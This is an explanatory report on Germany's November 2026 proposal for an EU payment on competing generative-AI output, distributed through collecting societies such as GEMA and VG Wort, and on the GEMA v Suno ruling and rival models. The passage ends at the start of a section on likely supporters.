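# Collecting societies in Germany's November 2026 proposal on payment for AI output

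## What is a collecting society, and what may it do in Germany?

In November 2026 the German government proposed that the European Union require generative AI providers to pay when their systems produce content, such as texts, music or videos, that competes with human work. Collecting societies would pass the money on to rights holders, according to *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten* (Schwarzkopp, 2026), which draws on a dispatch by the news agency dpa.

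A collecting society manages rights for many rights holders at once, collects payment for the use of their works and passes it on. Rights holders are the authors, performers, publishers and producers who hold copyright or a related right. Societies exist because copyright creates many small debts. A pub plays several hundred songs in an evening, and neither the landlord nor the songwriters could afford to find each other and agree on a price. A society's powers to deal with such debts depend on the kind of right involved.

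### Rights to refuse and rights to be paid

An advertising agency that wants to use a well-known song in a car advert needs permission, because the songwriter holds an exclusive right, which is a right to allow or forbid a use. The songwriter, or a music publisher acting on the songwriter's behalf, can sell a licence, hold out for a higher fee, or refuse for personal reasons, in which case the agency needs another song.

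Once a novel is on the market, a public library in Germany may lend it without asking permission. Section 27 of the German Copyright Act gives the novelist a statutory remuneration claim, which is a right to be paid for a use that the law allows and the rights holder cannot forbid. The federal and state governments pay for the loans, and borrowers pay nothing. The governments paid €14.08 million in 2025, of which €9.12 million went to VG Wort, the society for texts, according to its annual report, *Geschäftsbericht 2025*. The collecting societies, rather than individual novelists, negotiate the amount with the governments. In 2025 the two sides agreed on higher payments from 2026, subject to the finance ministers' approval.

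The novelist cannot bill the library directly, either, because only a collecting society may enforce the claim. Lawyers call this rule mandatory collective exercise. German law usually applies it to statutory remuneration claims, as Robert Staats notes in *Gesetzliche Regelungsansätze bei KI-Nutzungen urheberrechtlich geschützter Werke*. Staats was VG Wort's managing board member when he wrote the paper, which he presented as his personal view. The rule spares payers from dealing with many separate claimants, and it makes claims worth collecting that would be too small for any one author to pursue. It is harder on authors who never sign up with a society, since they cannot enforce the claim themselves.

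Rights holders can also hand exclusive rights to a society, as is normal in music. Clubs, broadcasters and streaming services buy licences from GEMA, the society for composers, lyricists and music publishers. A society has to offer a licence on fair terms to anyone who asks, so a songwriter who hands over an exclusive right gives up most of the power to refuse and is left, in practice, with something close to a right to be paid.

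GEMA and VG Wort, the two societies mentioned most often in the German debate, rely on statutory remuneration claims to very different degrees. GEMA booked €53.6 million from such claims in 2025, about 4% of its income. VG Wort collected about €76 million, half of its total, from just one, the private-copying levy on devices and storage media. Schwarzkopp describes the November proposal as a new remuneration claim against AI providers. If that is right, it resembles the library loan more than the car advert, and VG Wort's experience is a better guide than GEMA's.

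### From contract to payout

A songwriter or journalist signs a contract listing the rights the society may manage, and the society can act only within that list. VG Wort's contract, for example, already covers certain uses of AI inside companies, which VG Wort licenses together with the American society CCC. VG Wort's licences for all electronic use in companies, including AI, earned €1.71 million in 2025, so this business is still small.

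Most of the society's daily work is then to establish which works exist, who made them and who uses them. VG Wort keeps a database of about 693,200 television titles for the automatic recording of broadcasts, but journalists still have to report short news items themselves. Texts on the internet are tracked by electronic marking. In 2025 authors and publishers marked 38.9 million texts, and the system counted 37.4 billion visits to them.

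A society sells licences for exclusive rights. If the right is a remuneration claim, the use is already lawful, so the society only demands payment. It can also have another society collect the money. GEMA, for example, collects what VG Wort is owed for public performance in pubs and similar places, under a framework agreement from 1967. A framework agreement fixes terms for all members of an association of users, in this case the organisers of musical events. Such collection mandates accounted for €169.8 million of GEMA's income in 2025, or about an eighth.

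Before paying out, the society deducts its costs. VG Wort also puts about 2% of its domestic revenue into a pension scheme for authors and a smaller amount into a hardship fund. It divides the rest under a distribution plan, which sets out who gets how much. Its 2026 payout is based on the money it collected in 2025. In 2025 it paid €158.1 million to 142,539 recipients, including publishers, an average of about €1,100 each. Individual payments can be much smaller. Journalists whose articles appeared in press reviews received an average of €272 for that use.

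### The four main societies

GEMA is by far the largest German collecting society. Its membership grew by about 5,000 in 2025, to 103,094, according to its fact sheet *Year 2025*. It also acts for more than two million rights owners worldwide, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Germany's GEMA paid out $1.3B to rightsholders in 2025, up 1.4% YoY*. VG Wort represents more people but handles much less money.

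| | GEMA | VG Wort |
|---|---|---|
| Income in 2025 | €1,337.7 million | €150.6 million |
| Income in 2024 | €1,332.0 million | €165.6 million |
| Rights holders | 103,094 members | 367,745 entitled authors and publishers; 1,429 members |
| Administrative cost rate in 2025 | 14.1% of total income | 9.0% of domestic revenue |

GEMA and VG Wort calculate their cost rates differently. GEMA divides all its spending by all its income, while VG Wort subtracts its administrative income from its costs and divides the result by domestic revenue alone. Dividing VG Wort's full costs, including depreciation, by all its income from rights gives about 9.6%, so most of the gap remains. A likely reason is that GEMA has to find and bill many separate concert and event organisers, while much of VG Wort's income comes from a few large agreements.

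A rising cost rate is not always a sign of waste. VG Wort's rate rose from 8.1% to 9.0% in one year because its revenue fell while its net costs barely changed. The rate would fall if a large new source of income took only modest work to handle. Cornelißen (2026), in *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output*, points out that the societies would finance their part in the AI scheme from a deduction, as they do with their other income, and would therefore benefit from it themselves. This interest is relevant when weighing their arguments for the scheme.

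The word "member" has two meanings in the table. At VG Wort, an entitled person has signed a contract and can receive money, while a member can vote in the general meeting, which decides on changes to the distribution plan. Fewer than one in 250 entitled persons are members. By law, the others have a limited say through delegates they elect to take part in the meeting.

The other two societies matter because AI systems also generate images and recorded performances. VG Bild-Kunst acts for visual artists, photographers, illustrators and some film authors. It paid out €47.2 million in 2025, and its *Geschäftsbericht 2025* gives an average administrative cost rate of 15.26%. GVL acts for performers and the producers of recordings, and took in €257.9 million in 2025. A pop record therefore involves at least two societies, GEMA for the song and GVL for the singer and the label.

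### Duties and supervision

All four work under the Collecting Societies Act (Verwertungsgesellschaftengesetz, or VGG) of 2016, which implemented EU Directive 2014/26/EU on collective rights management in Germany. The Act is strict because societies have little competition. A composer whom GEMA turned away would have almost no alternative in Germany, and a radio station cannot get the same repertoire from a rival.

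Section 9 requires a society to manage a rights holder's rights on request and on reasonable terms, if the rights fall within its field and there is no objective reason to refuse. VG Wort, for example, cannot turn away new authors on the ground that they would reduce everyone else's share.

Section 34 imposes a corresponding duty towards users. A society must license anyone who asks, on objective and non-discriminatory terms that provide for fair payment. If they disagree over the price, section 37 lets the user go ahead by paying the amount it accepts and either depositing the disputed remainder or paying it under reserve. An AI company seeking a licence for rights held by GEMA could rely on the same rules, so a society that dislikes generative AI can dispute the price but has little scope to refuse a licence.

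Section 38 also requires societies to set tariffs, which are price lists for the rights they manage. If a society has a framework agreement, the rates in it count as tariffs. The duty to set tariffs covers remuneration claims as well as licences, so it is more relevant to a payment on AI output. Section 56 requires each society to publish its tariffs, standard contracts and distribution plan on its website.

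Collecting societies must also produce annual accounts and a yearly transparency report. The requirement for the report comes from Article 22 of the directive. According to the Austrian music society AKM's *Transparenzbericht 2025* (2026), the article prescribes the report's contents in detail so that audited figures are comparable across Europe. VG Wort's *Transparenzbericht 2025* includes, for instance, the licence requests the society refused and its costs for each category of rights. Outsiders can learn more from that breakdown than from the headline cost rates, which the two largest German authors' societies calculate differently.

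The German Patent and Trade Mark Office supervises collecting societies and checks whether they comply with the Act. A society needs the Office's permission to operate, and the Office can demand information, send representatives to meetings and order a society to stop a breach. It does not set prices as part of this role, so disputes over tariffs go to the Arbitration Board, a separate body at the same Office, and then to the courts.

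The Office also supervises how societies share money among themselves. It is reviewing how a group of them, the Münchner Gruppe, divides the fees for retransmitting television and radio programmes. The group has held back part of the income as a precaution, so a dispute between societies can delay payments to authors who are not involved in it.

Rights holders can also go to court, as one academic author did in 2019 when he sued VG Wort over its payments to the editors of collected volumes and its subsidies for scholarly publishing. The Munich Higher Regional Court held both practices unlawful in 2023. The Federal Court of Justice then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether societies may use their income to support culture in this way, and VG Wort expected an answer in 2026. In the meantime, VG Wort has suspended payments to these editors and new subsidies. VG Bild-Kunst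 reorganised its social and cultural support after the Munich ruling. Such practices can continue for years before anyone challenges them, and correcting them can take just as long. The rules may also change, since the Federal Ministry of Justice is evaluating the Act.

### Text and data mining

The proposal also depends on an exception to copyright. Training an AI model involves copying works, which normally requires permission. The text-and-data-mining exception, in Article 4 of Directive 2019/790 and section 44b of the German Copyright Act, permits copies of lawfully accessible works for automated analysis, free of charge, unless the rights holder has objected. This objection is called a reservation, or opt-out, and must be machine-readable for works on the internet. When Staats wrote in January 2026, lawyers still disagreed about what makes a reservation valid and whether the exception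 covers AI training at all. A case on the latter question, *Like Company v Google*, was before the Court of Justice. It is clearer that a developer needs a licence to train on a work with a valid reservation. Staats expected reservations to become routine in most creative fields because the exception pays rights holders nothing. GEMA has already declared one for its whole repertoire, for which it offers AI licences. The government's proposal would give rights holders a reason not to opt out. According to Schwarzkopp, only those who make their works available for training free of charge would share in the new payment, while those who object would continue to negotiate their own licences.

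## What did the German government propose in November 2026?

The free-release condition is one term in the German government's longer reply to the European Commission's consultation on copyright. Cornelißen notes that the government had not published the reply by 28 November 2026. Nearly everything known about it comes from a dpa dispatch of 27 November, which Der Aktionär's *Bundesregierung will KI-Anbieter zur Kasse bitten* (2026) carried and many other outlets summarised. The outlets' agreement on the terms therefore does not independently confirm them.

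### From a speech to a proposal

Stefanie Hubig, the federal justice minister, had at first preferred to wait. At a conference in November 2025, she said she hoped for clear rulings in the pending court cases, but that changes to the law would be up for discussion if the licence market did not pick up noticeably. She saw the EU as mainly responsible, according to a press release by Initiative Urheberrecht (2025), an alliance of creators' organisations. The text-and-data-mining exception does come from an EU directive, so Germany cannot rewrite it alone.

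A year later, at the 14th copyright conference on 9 November 2026, she proposed output remuneration, a payment that falls due when an AI system generates content. According to Cornelißen's account of the speech, it would apply "regardless of whether works are recognisable in the output". Robert Staats of VG Wort, the copyright scholar Martin Senftleben and GEMA (2026) had all called for rules on AI output before her. Cornelißen finds her wording close to that of the societies but sees no proof that the government took the idea from them.

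Meanwhile Wolfram Weimer, the minister of state for culture, was looking for allies. On 17 November Germany and ten other EU countries were calling for new copyright rules, according to Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026). When the EU's culture and media ministers met in Brussels three days later, the group had grown to fifteen, including France, Poland and Spain. They asked the Commission to present a bill as soon as possible, according to Hesse's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2026). They wanted AI companies to pay creators fairly for using their works. Weimer also called for more openness about training data and better ways to enforce existing rights, but said AI companies should keep lawful access to protected content.

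To pass in the Council, a law normally needs the support of at least fifteen member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Fifteen governments asked for a bill, but their reported demands would fit a payment for training as well as one for output. The dpa report on Germany's own model came a week later, and there is no sign yet that the other fourteen governments support it. On 3 December, thirteen states, again at Germany's initiative, called for a revision of EU copyright rules that would oblige AI companies to pay creators, according to Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026).

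The Justice Ministry has confirmed the German paper's aim in general terms. On 27 November, a spokesman said it was an "important concern" that authors receive an appropriate share of the value that generative AI creates, according to the news agency dts in *Urheberrecht* (2026). The details in the same report, such as the role of collecting societies, came from unnamed sources.

### The reported terms

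Providers of generative AI services would pay. Under the EU AI Act, a provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market, while a deployer uses a system in a professional capacity. If the proposal uses the terms in the same way, Suno, an American company whose service generates songs, would owe the money, and an advertising agency that makes a jingle with Suno would not. The agency might still pay indirectly, since Cornelißen expects providers to add the payment to their prices. Schwarzkopp also gives Udio and Google's Lyria as examples from music.

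The stated aim of charging for content that competes with human work is to give rights holders "a fair share" of the value that the use of AI systems creates in the EU. In copyright, people usually pay because they have copied, performed or lent a particular work, whereas this charge is justified by the fact that an AI system trained on human works can take customers from the people who made them.

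A composer who released works for training free of charge would instead receive a share of the output remuneration through a collecting society. A composer who objected could try to negotiate a licence, as large companies already do. Schwarzkopp points to Warner Music's agreement with Suno and Universal Music's with Udio, both of which also settled lawsuits. Few individual composers could expect an AI company to negotiate with them, and Cornelißen believes the government wants to make free release attractive to such small rights holders.

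Three further demands concern the rules for training:

- Anyone who offers a model on the EU market would have to prove that it complies with EU copyright law, wherever the training took place.
- Rights holders would find it easier to declare a reservation.
- They would also be able to check whether AI companies had respected it.

The duty of proof would go beyond existing law. The AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including reservations of rights. A company with a sound policy can still train on a novel whose publisher has objected, and at present the publisher has to find that out. Under the German proposal, the company would have to show that it had left the novel out or obtained a licence. Schwarzkopp doubts how much this can still achieve, given how widely people already use tools such as Suno. A company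 may have no complete record of the data used to train a model years ago, and removing a single work from a trained model is difficult.

The payment model would also be weaker if AI companies could ignore reservations unnoticed, because a rights holder who objected might then receive neither a licence fee nor a share.

AI systems search the web for current articles and summarise them, so fewer readers visit publishers' sites and publishers lose advertising and subscription income. On this issue, the government asks the Commission only to review whether EU copyright law has gaps and whether press publishers can enforce their existing right in practice. That right, in Article 15 of Directive 2019/790, lets them control how online services use their publications, but it does not cover very short extracts. A newspaper publisher would therefore have an interest in both parts of the German paper,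 the general payment, of which it would want a share, and better protection against summaries.

The government also warns that new rules could make foundation models, the large models that many other AI products are built on, more expensive or less available. For example, a provider could switch off music generation for European users if it thought the payment was too high. The warning also applies to the government's own proposal, and AI companies will probably quote it when the rate is discussed.

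### Why output and not training?

Most of the legal dispute so far has been about training, but a payment for training would be hard to enforce. A rights holder who sues has to prove that the company used a particular work, and according to Cornelißen this usually succeeds only if the work is recognisable in the output. A crime writer's novels may have helped a model learn how to build suspense even if none of their sentences appear in its output.

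Gathering evidence takes a lot of work even when the songs do reappear in the output, as GEMA's case against Suno shows. The Munich regional court decided the case on 31 July 2026 (LG München I, 2026, case no. 42 O 763/25). GEMA had sued over six pieces of music, including "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". Suno produces two recordings within seconds of each request, and more than ten million people had used it by May 2024.

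GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in the original lyrics, the title and a musical style such as "70s, Disco". They gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. They entered 338 requests for the six pieces, including 176 for the German hit "Atemlos durch die Nacht". GEMA chose the resulting recordings that it believed showed the infringement most plainly. It argued that lyrics determine little of a tune beyond the stress of the syllables, so the model must have stored the music.

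GEMA had an advantage that many claimants lack, because the court found that Suno's training data contained the songs, among millions of complete recordings. Suno had copied them from YouTube, bypassing a technical barrier against downloading. Without such a finding, GEMA would have had to rely on the similar recordings to prove the training as well.

GEMA also had to show that it held the rights, so between September 2024 and October 2025 it signed supplementary agreements on AI with composers and music publishers. The lyricist Fred Jay's son signed for him. One composer did not sign any agreement with GEMA. GEMA could manage this work for six well-known pieces, but it could hardly repeat it for every song in its repertoire, with dozens of test requests for each.

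GEMA won most of what it asked for. The court prohibited Suno from doing four things without GEMA's consent:

- copying the songs in the United States to train a music model;
- storing them in such a model in Germany;
- making them available to the public in Germany by offering the model or a service based on it;
- copying and making available the altered versions that appeared in the output.

Each breach can cost Suno up to €250,000. For four of the six pieces, Suno must also disclose how extensively it used them and what it earned, and it is liable for damages.

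The Munich court's ban on copying in the United States does not seem to weaken the case for a payment on output. The court ruled on training abroad, but it applied American law, according to Cornelißen's report of Hubig's speech. Copyright is territorial, so a court normally judges a copy under the law of the country where it was made. GEMA won on this point, but EU legislators could not have helped it to win, and they cannot stop American courts or Congress from taking a more permissive view of AI training. An EU payment that depended on training would probably miss copies made in America too, so companies could avoid it by training there, as Suno did.

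Hubig answers that EU law governs the generation of content in the EU, wherever the company trained the model. The duty to prove compliance similarly depends on offering a model in the EU. Suno had a strong connection with Germany because it stored its model on servers there for German users. Another provider might use a computer in Virginia to answer requests from Berlin, so an EU law would have to say whether the user's location or the server's counts. If the server's location counted, providers could avoid the payment by moving their servers out of the EU.

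Suno disagreed with the judgment and wanted to examine its options, including an appeal, according to a photo caption in Schwarzkopp's article. No appeal is confirmed. An appeal would go to the Munich Higher Regional Court, which could reach different conclusions on both the facts and the law. In the meantime, GEMA can enforce the four bans if it provides security of €150,000 for each. The argument for a payment on output does not depend on the final result. Even if GEMA wins again, it will have established its rights in only six pieces of music, and writers or composers whose works leave no recognisable trace in the output will still have no evidence to show a court.

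### What is still open?

Neither a rate nor a basis for calculating one has become public. The basis matters because a percentage of revenue would bring in nothing directly from pieces that users make for free, while a fixed fee per piece could exceed what a subscriber pays for it. At the time of the case, Suno let non-subscribers make ten pieces a day for free. Its $10 monthly subscription covered 500 pieces, or two cents each if the subscriber used them all, and a $30 subscription lowered that price to 1.5 cents.

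It is also unclear what counts as competing content. Cornelißen thinks advertising copy and generated images are likely to qualify, but finds it completely uncertain whether computer code or a list of software tests would. Even for music, the answer may depend on how a piece is used. A song generated for a friend's birthday may replace nothing, because nobody would have hired a songwriter, but the same song in a shop's background playlist may replace one that GEMA licenses. Suno could hardly track how every piece its users make is used. A law would more likely treat whole categories, such as music or images, as competing with human work, so some of the payment would be for uses that didn't replace any paid human work.

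Press reports name GEMA and VG Wort as examples of societies that might handle the money, but none names a society that would be in charge. A chatbot that writes a story, illustrates it and reads it aloud could concern VG Wort, VG Bild-Kunst and GVL. Since the proposal is for the whole EU, societies in other member states would also have claims, and they would need to agree with the German societies on who bills a provider that serves all of Europe.

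There is also no formula for dividing the income. If a provider has to pay even when no existing work is recognisable in a generated song, output remuneration is easier to claim but harder to divide, because it is unclear from the song which composers should receive the money.

When asked how the government would enforce the payment against Chinese companies, the ministry's spokesman did not answer and referred to upcoming consultations at EU level, dts reports. A company with no office or assets in the EU may be under little pressure to pay, and its competitors would then bear a cost that it avoids.

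### The EU timetable

The Commission has closed its consultation but has not yet presented a draft. Its work programme includes a package of laws for the second quarter of 2027 that will also affect copyright, according to Cornelißen. The Commission alone decides whether to include the German model in that package. The European Parliament and the member states in the Council would then negotiate the text, and either could change or remove the payment.

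Creators are unlikely to be paid soon. The Commission proposed the current copyright directive in September 2016, and member states had until June 2021 to implement it. At the same pace, a proposal made in the second quarter of 2027 would take effect in national law around the beginning of 2032. A regulation could be faster because it applies directly in all member states. Either way, societies would still have to agree on a tariff and a distribution plan before any composer or journalist was paid.

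## Why pay through collecting societies and not by direct licence, tax or fund?

AI companies can buy licences directly from rights holders without any new law, as Suno did from Warner Music. The case for using collecting societies is based on the view that most composers and writers will never get such a deal.

### Where direct licences fall short

*Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung für Kreative* (Senftleben 2026) attributes much of the problem with direct licences to the cost of bargaining. One contract with a large publisher gives an AI developer thousands of books. A contract with a poet also takes lawyers' time but brings in only a few dozen poems, so the developer will probably sign with the publisher and leave the poet out. Senftleben, a professor of intellectual property law at the University of Amsterdam, sees a high risk of a winner-takes-all outcome.

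The deals so far fit this pattern. Large AI companies usually sign with large publishers and producers, according to *Stellungnahme für das öffentliche Fachgespräch des Ausschusses für Kultur und Medien* (de la Durantaye, 2026), a statement for the Bundestag's culture committee. De la Durantaye, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, thinks this entrenches the power that both sides already have. She adds that developers build general-purpose models from enormous, varied collections, where a single work hardly matters. They then train particular applications on small, specialised datasets, where each item is harder to replace and so worth more. A novelist with three books probably has nothing to sell at that stage, though a publisher of medical textbooks may.

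A licence fee also depends on what happens to a company that doesn't pay, and even established rights holders may decide not to sue. In the summer of 2026, journalists at the Swiss news site Watson asked ChatGPT for a new adventure of Globi, a blue parrot whose rhymed stories have been popular in Switzerland since 1932. ChatGPT produced the rhymes and pictures, and added the publisher's logo without being asked. *KI und Urheberrecht: Schweiz plant Vergütung, Lizenzpflicht und Beweislastumkehr* (Steiger, 2026) reports that the publisher believes the result infringes its copyright and trademarks, but does not intend to sue the American company behind ChatGPT. The copying was obvious in this case. An illustrator whose style appears in a generated picture has even less to threaten with, because copyright does not protect style.

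Authors can miss out on income even when their publisher makes a deal with an AI company. Under a buy-out contract, an author hands over the rights for a single fee and has no contractual claim to later income. Other authors are contractually entitled to a share of licence income, but Senftleben warns that their publisher could call its agreement with an AI company a "data supply contract" and deny that the money is licence income. Copyright law gives authors a right to fair payment that overrides such contracts, but Senftleben cites empirical research suggesting that many do not use it because they fear that producers will blacklist them as difficult.

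If only a collecting society can enforce the claim, the society demands the money from the AI company and the author does not have to confront the publisher. In Senftleben's version, the author also cannot sign the claim away. Germany already has comparable claims for streaming.

### What direct licences do better

Senftleben concedes that a good direct licence may still bring an author more than a society's flat rate. He also sees societies as having a practical disadvantage in selling training material, because they often hold the rights to a work but no digital copy of it. A publisher can hand over a whole catalogue of files as soon as the contract is signed, so a developer that needs clean text quickly may prefer the publisher, even if the society represents more authors.

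This weakness matters less for a payment on output, which a society can demand without delivering anything. It could still affect the German model, because rights holders would earn their share by making works available for training. A composer may permit training without supplying a recording. If a novel exists only in print or behind a paywall, the developer still has to get the text, and the publisher could charge for the file. It is unclear from press reports of the German terms whether the novel would then still count as free of charge.

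Direct licensing also gives rights holders more control. Staats wants the law to respect those who plan their own AI business and those who reject AI on principle. A composer who licenses directly can accept a tool that helps people with disabilities make music and refuse one that generates advertising jingles. A collecting society can hardly make such distinctions, because it has to offer licences to everyone on non-discriminatory terms.

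### A basic payment that members can give up

Senftleben considers three ways of combining licences with a payment on output. A legislature that wanted as much money as possible for creators could demand both. One that wanted to balance creators' interests against the benefits of AI could make all training free and leave creators with the payment as their only income from it, in which case an author would lose the power to keep a work out. His third option, a compromise, links licences and the payment as follows:

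1. An AI system generates a text, an image or a piece of music that would qualify for copyright if a human had made it. The provider, and possibly the user as well, then owes a fair payment.
2. A collecting society receives the money and passes parts of it on to societies in other creative fields.
3. Every author or other rights holder who has joined a society receives a basic payment. In return, AI developers may train on their works.
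4. A member who can get a better deal tells the society that he or she is giving up the basic payment, and licenses the works individually.
5. A member who wants no part in AI makes the same declaration but grants no licence. Developers may then not use the works, and the member receives nothing.

Output that copies protected parts of an existing work would remain illegal. Globi's publisher, for example, could take the basic payment and still sue over output that copies the parrot character.

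Senftleben also expects the basic payment to help authors judge their publishers' AI deals. If the basic payment were €300 a year and an author's share of the publisher's deal were €120, the author would know that the publisher had negotiated badly or was keeping too much.

But knowing this may not help much. In Senftleben's model, a publisher's licence takes the works it covers out of the collective scheme, so the author in this example would lose the €300. An author with a buy-out contract could lose it and get nothing in return. To make up the loss, both would have to demand more from their publishers, and Senftleben himself explains why authors rarely dare to. The model gives better protection to authors who control their own rights than to those who have sold them. One remedy would be to let authors keep their part of the basic payment whatever their publisher signs, though AI companies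 would object to paying twice for the same book.

The reported German terms would also make rights holders choose between a share and a licence of their own. This similarity alone does not show that the government drew on Senftleben's article.

Senftleben's model and the German proposal may differ in how they treat people who do nothing. Under Senftleben's model, a songwriter who belongs to GEMA receives the basic payment until he or she gives it up. The German condition of free release might require an active step, or only that no reservation is declared. If the law treated GEMA's reservation for its entire repertoire as an objection by each of its members, they would get no share until GEMA withdrew the reservation, and would depend on what GEMA earned from its own AI licences.

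### Payment for both training and output

The German government would keep the text-and-data-mining exception and reward rights holders who stay in it. Staats would instead have legislators state that the exception does not cover AI training at all. Rights holders would then not have to choose whether to stay in it, and developers would need a licence for every protected work, from the rights holder or a collecting society.

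He expects these negotiations to be unequal, even when a collecting society conducts them, because the companies on the other side are so powerful. He therefore suggests that legislators consider requiring developers to conclude contracts and disclose more about their training data, and making it easier to prove that a developer used a work. He cites a settlement between Anthropic and authors in the United States, which came with a searchable database of titles, as evidence that companies can name the works they used.

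A society would also collect a flat-rate payment for output from deployers in Germany or the EU, such as an advertising agency that makes a jingle with Suno. People who use AI privately, such as a father who makes a birthday song, would owe nothing. Under the German terms, Suno itself would pay, perhaps for both songs.

According to Staats, this would not be double payment, because a provider and a deployer use the work in two different ways. In a 2025 article, De la Durantaye had taken the opposite view and wanted a payment on output only if no paid licence existed. Staats has a point legally, since copyright law often requires separate payment for separate uses. The economic difference is smaller, because Suno would probably add the cost of its training licences to its subscription price, and the agency would then bear both charges.

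The plan has another drawback for deployers. Staats would make generated content lawful to use only if the provider had a licence for its training material. An agency would therefore rely on licences it had not negotiated and could hardly check. If Suno had missed some, the agency might infringe the new right Staats proposes, even if it had paid the society in full. Large companies could ask providers for a guarantee, but a self-employed designer would have to take the provider's word.

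### A levy on revenue

De la Durantaye bases her own plan on a mismatch between copyright law and the harm that creators fear. Developers do most of their copying during training, which does not in itself take work from anyone. Illustrators lose work later, when customers use the finished system, often without any copying that copyright law covers. She would charge AI companies a levy based on the revenue their services earn in the territory concerned. Societies would pay the money to rights holders, taking into account what each had already earned from licences.

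She would also leave more training free than Staats would. Research projects may already copy works without permission or payment, and she thinks this exception should cover those that publish open datasets or open general-purpose models. Such models let smaller European companies build their own products, many of which, such as tools for medical diagnosis, do not compete with artists. Companies that keep their datasets and models to themselves would still need licences for works with a reservation.

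Taking licence income into account avoids the all-or-nothing choice in the German terms. A photographer who had sold ten pictures to an AI company for €50 would not have to give up a levy payment of €200. De la Durantaye leaves the exact method open, and societies would need confidential information about how much Warner Music or a large publisher had received from each AI company and how much of it had reached the artists.

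| | Who pays for output? | How may developers train? | Can a rights holder have both a licence fee and a share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported German terms | Provider | Free of charge on released works, by licence on others | No |
| Senftleben | Provider, possibly also the user | On members' works unless they opt out | No |
| Staats | Deployer | By licence only | Yes |
| De la Durantaye | AI company | Free for open research; otherwise by licence if there is a reservation | Yes, but the fee affects the share |

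### A tax or a public fund

If a levy depends on revenue and not on particular works, a tax office could collect it too. Tax offices already audit large companies, and they would not need to show whose rights they represented. The state could also use the money to help people whom collecting societies do not reach, such as illustrators who never signed a contract with VG Bild-Kunst.

A tax would be harder to introduce across the EU than a copyright law, because tax law normally requires all 27 governments to agree and copyright law does not. The tax revenue would also belong to the state, so a later parliament could spend it on something else. A collecting society collects money for rights holders and has to pay it out under published rules. Senftleben mentions the tax only in a footnote, which refers to work by the American copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson and also points to a proposal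 for a fund.

A fund's strength is that it can pay for future work. A 20-year-old composer who has released nothing yet has no music in any training dataset, so a share based on past works would pay her nothing, even though AI may make it much harder for her to start a career. A grant could help her write her first pieces. The economist Christian Peukert, writing in the same journal issue as Senftleben, argues that copyright policy on AI should secure a steady flow of new, high-quality works rather than concentrate on the use of existing ones. His argument counts against dividing all the money according to past success, though it does not require a fund.

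Staats opposes limiting the money to social and cultural purposes. He contrasts the payment with an older German idea, the "Goethe penny", which would have charged for the use of works whose copyright had expired and spent the proceeds on living artists. Nobody had a claim to that money, so a common fund made sense. But AI companies also use works by living authors who still hold their copyright, and Staats thinks these authors should be paid. Otherwise a novelist might have to apply for a grant to get money her books had helped to earn.

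A society could pay out most of the income and reserve part of it for grants. The Court of Justice has not yet decided how much societies may reserve for grants, but a new law on AI payments could settle the question for those payments by setting the share.

### Do the societies argue in their own interest?

Cornelißen objects that the societies would themselves benefit from the German plan, and this objection has some merit. At their 2025 cost rates, VG Wort would deduct about €9 million from every €100 million it handled, and GEMA about €14 million. The actual deductions could be lower, because a few large providers would be easier to bill than thousands of pubs. The money would cover costs, not provide a profit, but it would still pay for staff and give the societies more influence.

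The objection is a good reason to check their figures and to ask whether somebody else could do the job more cheaply, but it does not refute the argument about bargaining costs, which two university professors also make. The German terms could even hurt GEMA's existing business, because a composer who released songs for free to qualify for a share would be giving away what GEMA is trying to sell to AI companies.

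### Other plans that use societies

The European Parliament's resolution of 10 March 2026 on copyright and generative AI is not binding, but Parliament would have to approve any EU law based on the German proposal. Parliament wants fair payment for creators and voluntary collective licences for each creative sector, open to individual authors and small firms. It rejected a global licence that would let AI providers train their systems for a flat-rate payment.

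Unlike such a global licence, the German terms would let rights holders object and keep their works out. Many members of Parliament might still dislike the condition that only free release earns a share. A voluntary licence, by contrast, depends on AI companies wanting it, and a company that believes its training is legal has little reason to buy one.

In an earlier draft of the resolution, the German member Axel Voss suggested a register of reservations at the EU's intellectual property office. Staats argues that the effort is misplaced, because a more effective register would leave fewer works for the exception to cover. A register would be more useful under the German proposal, because it could also show which rights holders had chosen the payment.

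Switzerland plans to combine strong exclusive rights with extended collective licences. These let a society license its members' works and, by law, comparable works by non-members unless they object. Such licences suit AI because no developer could find every author of millions of web pages. German law has allowed them since 2021, so they do not need a new kind of claim. However, the society must first find a developer willing to buy a licence.

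Steiger summarises the Swiss plans from a talk that Lena Leuenberger of the Swiss Federal Institute of Intellectual Property gave on 26 October 2026. They also include more openness about training, a claim to payment from foreign AI providers, and a reversal of the burden of proof in favour of rights holders. A company would then have to show that it had not used a work. Under such a rule, GEMA could have avoided much of the prompting it did for the Suno case. The plans are at an early stage. The government had planned to open a public consultation by the end of 2026, according to the Bundeskanzlei's *FAQ KI und Urheberrecht*, but Leuenberger now thinks spring 2027 is possible.

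ProLitteris, the Swiss society for texts and images, already sells such licences for a narrower purpose. They allow companies to translate, summarise and analyse protected sources with AI internally (Reporting Times, 2026). In *The AI revision of the Copyright Act (CopA)*, ProLitteris calls for the reform to let rights holders choose between individual and collective licences, and expects collective licences to be central. It also opposes free exceptions for research because, it argues, technology companies often support such projects and later turn them into products. De la Durantaye would answer that the public benefits from open research even if companies use it. Her condition that the results be open is meant to prevent companies from keeping the benefit to themselves.

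India has considered a much stricter model. A December 2025 working paper by a committee of the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a mandatory licence for AI training. Developers would be allowed to use any work they had lawful access to, and rights holders could not refuse. A central body formed by collecting societies would receive a share of the developers' revenue, at a rate set by a government-appointed committee. Nasscom, India's technology industry association, dissented and preferred an exception that required no payment but let rights holders opt out. The paper was a basis for consultation and did not oblige anyone to pay.

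The Indian model would be the simplest to run, because no society or developer would have to track objections. It is close to the version of Senftleben's plan in which authors lose their veto, and the European Parliament rejected this kind of flat-rate licence three months later.

### Who is likely to support the German terms?

Creators' groups and the technology industry had set out their main demands before the dpa report of 27 November, and these give some idea of which terms they would accept in Germany.

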